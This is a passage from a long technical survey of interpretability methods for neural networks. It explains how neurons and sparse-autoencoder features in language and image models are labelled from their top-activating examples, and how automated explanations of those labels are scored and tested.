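The trigger examples came from the text on which the model had trained. With other choices of text, the neuron in BERT seemed to stand for song meanings, dated events or things in pockets, depending on the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 198,085 sentences from novels, and a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences. BERT adds a special token at the start of every sentence, and they used its 768 last-layer activations for this token as a summary of the sentence.

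Neuron 221 was typical. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron studied. Within a single list, the patterns were fairly strong. When the annotators found a pattern in ten sentences, it covered an average of 6.8 of them for a neuron's top ten, 6.9 for a random direction's top ten, and 5.1 for a random set.

One of the three causes the researchers proposed is that each collection covers a narrow and distinctive part of the language. A simple classifier using only BERT's 768 activations identified a sentence's collection with high accuracy, so the collections occupy different regions of activation space.

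Another cause is that similar inputs have similar activations, as with Szegedy and colleagues' images, so sentences on one topic form a cluster. The table shows how these two causes can produce the illusion in an imaginary network with two neurons.

| Collection | Kind of sentence | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Meanings of songs | 5 | 8 |
| Questions | School exams | 2 | 9 |
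| Questions | Jobs | 1 | 7 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 5 | −6 |
| Encyclopedia | Census figures | 3 | −7 |
| Encyclopedia | Animals | 0 | −8 |

The questions that most strongly activate neuron A are about songs, while the encyclopedia sentences that most strongly activate it describe dated events. Neuron A's activation doesn't separate the two clusters, but neuron B's does, so the network as a whole still distinguishes songs from dates.

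Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network may represent a concept:

- For a global concept, there is a direction along which the concept becomes more common, whatever the starting point.
- For a dataset-level concept, there is such a direction, but only within the region that one kind of text occupies.
- For a local concept, related sentences form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

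Songs and dated events are local concepts in the table. A top-ten list can look equally coherent in all three cases.

To look for global and dataset-level concepts, the researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often a word occurred in each group. They repeated this for every neuron and for 915 words that were common in every collection. Within single collections, the counts rose or fell steadily across the five groups in 23% to 30% of cases, compared with the 1.7% expected if their order were random. In about 1.6% of cases, the counts rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. Chance would produce this in only about one case in 100 million if the collections were independent, so some directions do have a consistent relation to words. But most of the relations that appear in one collection do not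 hold in the others.

They also tested whether the patterns in top-ten lists come from clusters by measuring how closely the similarities among a list's sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. They concluded that the patterns arise mainly from clusters. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are so low that it is better evidence that clusters contribute to the patterns than that they are the main source.

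The third cause is annotator error. Six people shared the work, with two assigned to each list. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per list and another found 1.6. The two annotators disagreed about whether a list had a pattern in 8% of cases for neurons, 18% for random directions and 38% for random sets.

Different neurons' lists can also contain the same sentences. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the places on the lists. Leaving out these unusual questions did not remove the illusion.

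Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections. Merging the collections into one ranking can hide a pattern that appears in only one of them. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection had higher activations than all ten from the other, so a merged top ten would omit the second collection's sentences and the pattern they show.

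### Interpretable at first glance

Researchers at Anthropic used top examples to compare whole models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to build a transformer whose neurons would be easier to understand. They suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This idea, called the superposition hypothesis, would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

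To discourage this, they changed the function that turns each neuron's weighted total into its activation. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each number by its softmax:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

If one neuron has a total of 4 and three others have 0, the activations remain close to (4, 0, 0, 0). If each of the four has a total of 1, the activations are 0.25 each. The function thus preserves a feature concentrated in one neuron and shrinks one spread across several.

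The researchers trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, in five sizes from 1 to 64 layers. Three of the researchers then judged 60 random neurons from each model. For each neuron they saw about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, that strongly activated it at some point. Shades of red marked the activation at each token. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from.

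| Layers | Interpretable without SoLU | Interpretable with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 | 33% | 42% |

For the four smaller model sizes combined, the difference is more than five times its standard error. For the largest size, it is about 5 neurons out of 60, or roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The researchers suggested that neurons in the largest models might represent ideas too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes.

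The judges also applied different standards. One accepted only about 20% of the neurons in the ordinary models, while the other two accepted about 40%. In discussion afterwards, the stricter judge seemed less willing to ignore small activations.

Elhage and colleagues specified that they had measured whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation on quick inspection. The judges did not see text that fitted the proposed rule without activating the neuron, unless it was in the same passage as text that did activate it.

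The models' design also made some patterns hard to find in a list of the strongest activations. With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. It gives the same result for (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0) as for (4, 0, 2, 0), so later layers can still use these patterns after SoLU has made them small.

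To look for them, the researchers examined examples from the whole range of activation. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. After normalization, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to these words. The researcher knew which examples were which while sorting them, but considered the effect too striking to be due to bias.

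In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for models designed to make strong activations clear. SoLU is designed to do this, so it may have scored better on the test by moving other meanings into weaker activations.

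Some of the labels had support independent of the top-ranked texts. In a one-layer model, a neuron can only raise or lower the scores of output tokens, and researchers can calculate this effect from the weights. One neuron's top texts were in base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The weights showed that this neuron makes random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. In models with more layers, a neuron can also act through later layers, so this check is less complete.

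### Twenty texts for every neuron

In 2022 Neel Nanda, who had contributed to the SoLU study, launched Neuroscope, a website with a page for every neuron in the feed-forward layers of various language models. As with Microscope for image networks, readers could look up a neuron without running the model. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), Neuroscope covered 25 models, including four versions of GPT-2 and several small models with and without SoLU, and for each neuron stored the 20 sequences that activated it most, each 1,024 tokens long.

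| Text that the models read | Tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText, a collection of web pages | 9 billion |
| The Pile, a mixed collection | 2 billion |
| C4, another web collection, with Python code | 1.4 billion and 0.3 billion |

The collection depended on a model's training data. For models trained on OpenWebText, it contained nine billion tokens, or about 8.8 million sequences, so a page for one of these models shows about one sequence in 440,000.

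Each token's colour showed the neuron's activation on that token, as in Karpathy and colleagues' passages. Readers could see where the neuron was inactive, but only in texts that also contained one of its strongest activations.

Nanda called the method useful but somewhat unreliable. He thought a consistent pattern was fairly good evidence that the model represents a feature and that the neuron responds strongly to it, but not that the neuron represents only that feature. He thought the BERT illusion might arise because several features activate the same neuron to different degrees, so the top examples from each collection reflect the strongest feature in that collection. Ranking the model's own training text would help, but he did not think it would solve the problem.

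He also warned that labels can easily be too broad or too narrow. A neuron for forks may look like one for cutlery, and a neuron for fiction may look like one for romance novels if the collection contains mostly romances. He advised readers to form a hypothesis from the top texts and then try to disprove it. To help them do this, he provided code for an interactive version where they could type their own text and see the activation at each token.

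One of his examples is an imaginary neuron that responds to "Eiffel Tower", which the tokenizer splits into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". The neuron might need only "E", "iff" and "Tower", and respond just as strongly with another token in place of "el". Deleting either word would still stop the response, and deleting everything before the phrase would change nothing, so both results would be consistent with the label "Eiffel Tower". Only a test that replaces the tokens one at a time would show that "el" can be replaced.

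Garde and colleagues built a tool that combined Neuroscope with two newer methods, one that maps which tokens affect a neuron and one in which a language model writes an explanation of the neuron. They pointed out that all three start from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, where its behaviour may not be typical. Neuroscope's data also went into Neuronpedia, the site with the Gemma unit's list of titles. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small and also used data from OpenAI.

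## Machine-written explanations and sparse features, 2023 to 2026

Neuroscope collected the texts that activate each neuron most, but people still had to read them. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 for this step. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they published a machine-written explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400).

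Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Find the five excerpts with the highest activation at any single token.
3. Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens and activations, and have it write a short explanation.
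4. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's score.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give slightly different numbers in the class notes *Automated Interpretability* (50,000 excerpts, of which the top 20 went into the explanations). They add that the team found that highly activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones.

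The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Bills and colleagues also tested explanations more directly. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average. An explanation scores 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the average. Because this test took a lot of computation, the team mostly used the correlation.

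### How the scores were distributed

OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores fell in later layers, and fell sharply for larger models. When Lee and colleagues rescored random neurons with a different model making the predictions, GPT-4's explanations averaged about 0.12. Neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 averaged only 0.23 in the new test. Some of this drop is expected, because a selection of high scores includes many that were high by luck.

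The team could raise the scores by explaining directions, which are combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. A program started from a random direction, then repeatedly had GPT-4 explain it and adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better. The resulting directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of single neurons. Because the program had optimized them for this score, the result shows that easily explained directions exist but doesn't show whether the model uses them.

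The choice of excerpts for step 4 also affects the score. Most neurons are inactive on nearly all random excerpts, which leaves little to predict. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random excerpts and ones that strongly activate the neuron. These scores were higher than those from random excerpts alone.

To see why, suppose the imaginary unit with properties A and B is run on a million excerpts and, for simplicity, has one activation per excerpt. Its activation is 8 on the 1,000 excerpts with A, 2 on the 19,000 with B, and zero on the rest. The explanation mentions only A, so the prediction is 8 for excerpts with A and zero for all others.

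| Excerpts used for scoring | How often this happens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All million | – | 0.68 |
| Five top and five random, with no random one active | 90% | 1.00 |
| Five top and five random, with one random one showing B | 9% | 0.99 |
| Ten random, with none active | 82% | Impossible to calculate |

The explanation leaves out 19 of every 20 excerpts that activate the unit but almost always gets a nearly perfect top-and-random score. OpenAI allows for this by describing a score of 0.8 as a sign that GPT-4's explanation covers most of what the neuron does when it activates most strongly.

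### Testing the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the highest-scoring explanations. They randomly picked 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) with scores of at least 0.8.

For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of these phrases. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that about half of it fitted the explanation. They call the first figure precision and the second recall. The names are reversed in Gale and colleagues' study of image units, because there the activation is used to predict the property, rather than the explanation to predict the activation.

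One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in another about the Declaration of Independence, but not on the word "Thursday" in a third. Explanations taken from random other neurons scored zero overall, so GPT-4's explanations do contain information, but they describe the neurons much less accurately than OpenAI's scores suggest. Among the 300 neurons, higher OpenAI scores did not go with better results in the new test (the correlation was −0.1), although the scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that a relationship would be hard to detect.

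Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if a test excerpt contains "2001". OpenAI's scores used five top excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%.

Their test counts any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word is as much of an error as a strong one. Someone who thinks that only strong activations matter could still accept many of these explanations as descriptions of what activates the neuron most strongly.

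Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the role that their explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. No single neuron they tried changed the model's behaviour in this way, so they exchanged the activations of many neurons at once, choosing them by three methods:

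- at random;
- by how confidently GPT-4 had linked the neuron to the concept, such as numbers or places;
- by how closely the neuron's measured activations followed words for the concept in the test inputs.

On most tasks, GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random choice. The measured activations did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed a concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Activations were therefore a useful guide to a neuron's role when the researchers measured them on inputs with and without the concept. Explanations written from a few top excerpts lost most of that information.

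Some explanations are hard to test because their wording is vague. More than 30% of explanations contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. OpenAI also pointed out that an explanation based only on the input cannot show what a neuron's activation is used for. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

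### Features in place of neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short explanation of them can be accurate. From 2023, researchers increasingly explained the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Such a network has an encoder, which turns the model's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the originals from that list. In one common version, the steps are:

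1. Take the list x of a layer's activations at one token.
2. Give each feature i a score, wᵢ · x, where wᵢ is a list of weights that the encoder learns.
3. Keep the k highest scores as the activations fᵢ and set all the others to zero.
4. Rebuild x as the sum Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the decoder.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between x and the rebuilt version, and repeat with many tokens.

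In a hypothetical example, a layer has two neurons and its autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder uses the same directions to score features and to rebuild the layer's activations, and it keeps one feature at a time.

| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score of feature A | Score of feature B | Score of feature C | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
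| Music | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | A |
| Sport | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Law | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | C |

Neuron 2 responds to both sport and law, but each feature is active for only one topic. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations exactly in this example, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) equals the legal text's (3, 4). Real autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations of features and neurons. A language model reads an explanation and judges short excerpts in two ways. In "detection", it decides whether an excerpt contains anything that activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. Random explanations score about 0.5 on both.

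| Units explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features of Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 262,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token to make the comparison fairer to the neurons, but the features still scored much higher.

Ranked lists of top-activating examples remained as useful for features as they had been for neurons. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, so existing viewers could display it without modification. Training produces unlabeled directions, so researchers still have to find out what each one responds to. Random excerpts are even less helpful for features than they were for neurons. If a feature is active in one excerpt in 10,000, the chance that it is active in any of 40 random excerpts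 is 0.4%. Researchers therefore have to select excerpts by activation, though not necessarily those with the highest activations.

Some features have few activating examples to choose from. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in the large Gemma autoencoder were active no more than 200 times, and half of those were never active. Many more of the features became active when the researchers used text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

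### Neuronpedia's pages

Neuronpedia made the same change. Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia wrote in a comment to researchers who had trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small that he had uploaded more than 3,000 of their features for each of the model's 12 layers. Readers could browse each layer's features in order of top activation. He had also added what he called the "Anthropic dashboard", modelled on that laboratory's display.

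A unit's page on Neuronpedia can now include an explanation, plots and activating texts. Readers can also test their own text, change the unit's activation while the model generates text, and see a list of features with similar directions. By testing their own text, they can look for counterexamples, as Nanda had recommended for Neuroscope.

The explanations vary in quality. The site's *oai_token-act-pair* method adapts OpenAI's, using the original prompts with newer models. One of its explanations, for neuron 1950 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, is a statement that there is too little information to determine the behaviour of "neuron 4". The page shows no score for this explanation. A reader who looks at the activating texts will notice the problem, but a program that searches the explanations may not detect it.

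### Top examples or the whole range

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an explaining model examples from different levels of activation. Paulo and colleagues later did the same and measured what difference it makes. For more than 500 features, they showed Llama 3.1 70B activating excerpts of 32 tokens, usually 40 at a time, chosen in three ways. They then tested each explanation on 100 other activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and on 100 inactive ones. The table gives median scores, including those for a third test, "embedding", in which a small model compares the explanation's meaning with that of each excerpt.

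| Excerpts shown to the explaining model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences are small compared with those between features. When the model saw only top examples, half of the features had fuzzing scores between 0.64 and 0.83. Increasing the number of excerpts from 10 to 40 raised the fuzzing score as much as switching from top to random excerpts did.

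The choice of examples can matter a lot for a single feature. One feature's top examples led to the explanation that it responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" as a word for an enthusiast and the television character Buffy. The broader explanation raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Another feature's top examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. Given examples from the whole range, the explaining model missed the pattern and wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

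Explanations written from top examples were better at rejecting inactive text but missed more of the weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not have revealed this weakness. But their test gives the weakest tenth of activations the same weight as the strongest tenth, which favours explanations written from the whole range. If strong activations affect the model more, as Templeton and colleagues argued for Claude 3 Sonnet, the small advantage of whole-range explanations in the table may disappear.

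Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted individual texts, much as Templeton and colleagues had done. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with the older method of predicting activations, and 0.59 with detection. On a smaller set of features, human-written explanations scored about the same as Llama's in fuzzing and detection. Cost was another reason to automate the work. EleutherAI, the research group that developed this pipeline, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

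Researchers who study image networks were slower to change their tests. In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng extended the test of predicting activations from explanations to image units, and found that existing explanations, including those from Network Dissection, did poorly on it. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most studies with human judges still tested only whether an explanation matched the inputs that activated a neuron most.

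Choosing inactive excerpts at random can also make a test too easy. If a feature responds to "tackle" only in American football, an explanation that ignores the context will still score well, because few random excerpts mention fishing tackle. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also includes up to 50 excerpts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two language models write explanations and test each other's rather than their own.

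Even a careful test may give different results when repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the type of autoencoder did, for all four measures and both models. In the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in one measure, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features on one general collection of web text overlapped with the ten best on another less than chance would predict. Average scores changed much less, so readers would not see these differences in a paper that reports only averages.

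### Features of untrained networks

A good explanation score is often taken as a sign that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained autoencoders on the activations of several versions of the model:

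- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread, in one case including the lists of numbers that represent the tokens and in another leaving those as they were;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random list of numbers.

They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in every layer they tested, while the control stayed near chance.

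A network with random weights still represents a token the same way each time, at least before the surrounding text has an effect. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for a particular word, and "the word 'apple'" is then a correct explanation of that direction. The control removes this consistency, so its failure fits this account. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure that language already has, but leave open which. Like Szegedy and colleagues' random directions in image networks, the result shows that a readable pattern need not come from anything the network has learned in that layer.

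Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features respond to. They took each feature's top examples, calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token, and computed the entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The entropy H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise. A person reading the ranked lists might well notice that one set consists mostly of single repeated words. The average explanation score does not reflect this difference, because a simple feature with a correct explanation scores as well as an abstract one.

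Other results limit this finding. Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores did distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In work on chess games, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way that words are, so a random network would not already have features for them. They still consider the usual scores useful, but recommend comparing them with scores from a random model and separately measuring how abstract the features are.

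*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed some of an autoencoder's components at random values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones in explanation scores and three other kinds of test. Some training seems necessary, because when Paulo and colleagues used a completely random autoencoder on Gemma, its features scored only 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection.

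### Explaining a feature by its effects

Paulo and colleagues developed a test of what features of Gemma 2 9B contribute to the model's output. Random networks would do badly on such a test because they cannot predict text.

1. Choose 40 prompts that activate the feature, with equal numbers from five levels of activation, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active.
2. For ten of the prompts, increase the feature's activation and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. A language model explains the feature from these lists.
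3. For the other 30, let Gemma continue the text by up to eight tokens, once with the increase and once without.
4. Have another language model calculate how probable the explanation is after reading each continuation.

The score is the average of

log p(explanation | changed text) − log p(explanation | ordinary text).

If the changed text makes the explanation twice as probable, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Increasing a feature's activation enough can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which would be easy to explain, so the researchers compared features only at strengths that had the same overall effect on the output.

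One feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its activating texts share no simple pattern, and its explanation scored only 0.6 in detection. More generally, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on the new test. So some features that seem meaningless from their activating texts have effects that are easy to describe. The method could not explain any effects of features from a completely random autoencoder, even in late layers. It works less well for early layers, whose effects on the output are less direct.

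In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) started from neurons whose output weights promote a particular token, so they already knew each neuron's effect. They collected the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated each neuron most, then cut text from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. This resembles Tanaka's simplification of pictures, although it can remove only the start of a text. They used the shortened prompts to find which attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, activated the neuron. One head helped to activate a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as", whereas a list of the neuron's top texts would have mixed the two kinds of phrase.

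Other systems automate experiments on units instead of relying only on a ranked list of examples. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, is a language model with tools for studying units in image networks. It can start from a unit's top images, generate or edit images, measure the activations and choose another test. This resembles Lettvin and colleagues' work with the frog, except that a program now chooses the changes. On artificial units whose meaning the researchers knew, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an earlier system that used only examples, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

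### Standard practice at the end of 2026

The standard practice is still to collect the texts that activate a feature most and have a language model describe what they share. Neuronpedia labelled the Gemma unit with the famous titles this way. In research papers, researchers often also give the explaining model some texts with weaker activations, and they usually include inactive text in the tests. They have not agreed on a number or mixture of examples. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting how the examples were chosen (for instance, "top-10 from a pool of 100"), the text collection, the number of random draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability.

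Newer tools can describe activations without a ranked list. In 2026 Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activation at a given token in ordinary words. Each description covers only one token, but a feature is active on many. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* reports an attempt to use these descriptions to label features of Gemma 3 27B. The experiment covered 40 random features with at least 15 activating examples each. It used the top five examples to write each label and the next ten to test it, so the test missed a feature's weaker activations unless the feature had few examples beyond those 15.

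## Why ranking became the default and which assumptions came with it

A neuron viewer's list of top examples looks much like the row of shapes that Gross's group ranked for the hand cell. Machine-learning researchers may have taken the method from neuroscience, or they may have come to it independently because it is convenient and people in computer vision already sorted detections by score. The reasons given and the work cited in the early papers help to decide between these explanations.

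| Paper | Reason for looking at the strongest inputs | Neuroscience it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | The pattern that activates a unit most may be a good first description of it | Complex cells, and a remark that studying single neurons in the brain has limits too |
| Le and colleagues | A large test set will contain images close to the best possible one | Grandmother cells, hand and face cells, Hubel and Wiesel |
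| Zeiler and Fergus | Several strong activations show which variations a channel tolerates | A mathematical study of receptive fields, but none of the classic recordings |
| Girshick and colleagues | A unit can serve as an object detector | V1, as a comparison for older image features |
| Zhou and colleagues | The top images show which regions activate a unit and let people name it | Tanaka, for simplifying images |
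| Geva and colleagues | The patterns a unit stores should come from the training text | None |

The neuroscience explanation fits Le and colleagues best. They were looking for something like a grandmother cell, and they called their images "stimuli". They also cited Desimone's group as evidence that hand and face cells exist, but they did not adopt the group's cutouts and rearranged photographs.

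Machine-learning researchers took optimization from theoretical neuroscience. Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott had calculated the optimal stimuli of model cells, and Le and colleagues cite them for this. Zeiler and Fergus cite them too, as does *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*. The clearest line of citations from neuroscience therefore leads to images that a program builds rather than to ranked photographs.

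The computer-vision explanation fits Girshick and colleagues almost perfectly. Their system already sorted regions by class score, so they only had to sort them by a unit's activation instead. But researchers who build detectors compare the whole ranking with labelled objects and calculate the average precision, which also falls when the detector misses objects. If a collection contains 100 buses and a detector ranks 16 of them first but never finds the other 84, its average precision is only 16%, although its top 16 regions all contain buses. A unit inside a network has no labelled class to compare with, so researchers applied the sorting to units without this test.

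Ranking then spread from image networks to language models. Geva and colleagues credit the method to Erhan and colleagues and to one earlier study of text. By 2023 it was routine enough for OpenAI to list a "top activations pipeline" among the contributions to its work on explaining neurons. Two members of that project, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had earlier worked on the curve detectors.

Accounts that present the method as a legacy of neuroscience mostly came later. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues first described Hubel and Wiesel's cat experiments, then introduced artificial units with the word "similarly". A year later, Leavitt and Morcos traced the measurement of selectivity to physiology. In 2023, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues named their tool *Deephys* after electrophysiology, the recording of electrical signals from cells, although its basic display shows the images that activate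 a neuron most.

References are incomplete evidence, because people rarely cite what everybody in their field knows. Machine learning researchers had used terms such as "receptive field" for years. Most likely, the vocabulary and the hope that one unit stands for one thing came from neuroscience, while the practice of sorting examples by activation came from computer vision and from convenience.

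### Cheap to compute and easy to read

A program can collect the top examples for every unit in one pass over the data. For each unit, it stores the 20 highest activations so far and where they occurred. When a new activation exceeds the lowest of the 20, it replaces it. For the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the program stores about 6 million entries, however long the text is. Storing every activation for a billion tokens would require about 307 trillion numbers, or roughly 600 terabytes at two bytes each.

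The alternatives to ranking take more preparation. Network Dissection needs labelled pixels, and finding the sentiment unit took labelled reviews and a trained classifier. Optimization needs hand-chosen penalties. It is also awkward for text, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't move the word "cat" slightly towards "dog". Ranking works for any unit that outputs a number, and anyone who can read the texts or look at the pictures can form an opinion about the result.

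Efficiency does not explain why researchers kept the *strongest* examples, because in the same single pass a program could store a random sample of the inputs that activate a unit. It would keep the first 20 active inputs, then let the nth replace a randomly chosen stored input with probability 20/n. This takes no more storage than keeping the top 20 and represents the unit's active range much better.

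One reason to prefer top-activating examples is that they are easier to read. Examples that activate a unit weakly often look like a jumble, as the SoLU study found. The other reason is the belief that a unit's strongest response shows what the unit is for. Physiologists had worked with that belief for decades, and the neuroscience explanation is most useful for explaining this second reason.

### From one electrode to a billion tokens

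Even if the belief was reasonable for nerve cells, the conditions in a network are very different.

| | Nerve cell under an electrode | Unit in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually hours | As long as the researcher likes |
| Response to a repeated stimulus | Varies by chance | Normally the same |
| Size of the stimulus set | Often a few dozen | Millions of images or billions of tokens |
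| Other units in the layer | Mostly out of reach | All available at once |
| Connections | Mostly unknown | Every weight known |

Dey and colleagues likewise write that it usually takes decades of trial and error to find out which properties a group of brain cells is tuned to, whereas researchers can easily measure a network's activations on very large and diverse datasets.

The size of the dataset also changes what "strongest" means. The best of 30 paper shapes is in the top 3% of the stimuli tried, while the best 20 of a billion tokens are in the top 0.000002%.

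An imaginary unit shows how much this can matter. Of its inputs, 1% have property A and the other 99% have property B. Activations follow an exponential distribution in both groups, so strong ones are rarer than weak ones, but the mean is 2 for A and 1 for B. The share of all inputs with an activation above t is

0.01 e^(−t/2) + 0.99 e^(−t),

where the first term comes from A and the second from B. If an experimenter tries 30 random inputs, the best one will have property B about 95% of the time. The top 20 of a billion inputs all have activations above about 26. At that level, inputs with A outnumber inputs with B by about 5,000 to 1, so the whole list will almost certainly show A. Yet A accounts for only 2% of the unit's total activation.

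Here the physiologist's small sample gives the more typical picture, but a billion inputs are better for discovering that the unit responds to A at all, since 30 inputs would probably miss it. The outcome depends on how quickly strong activations become rare in each group, which the top 20 examples don't show.

### The peak and the stimulus set

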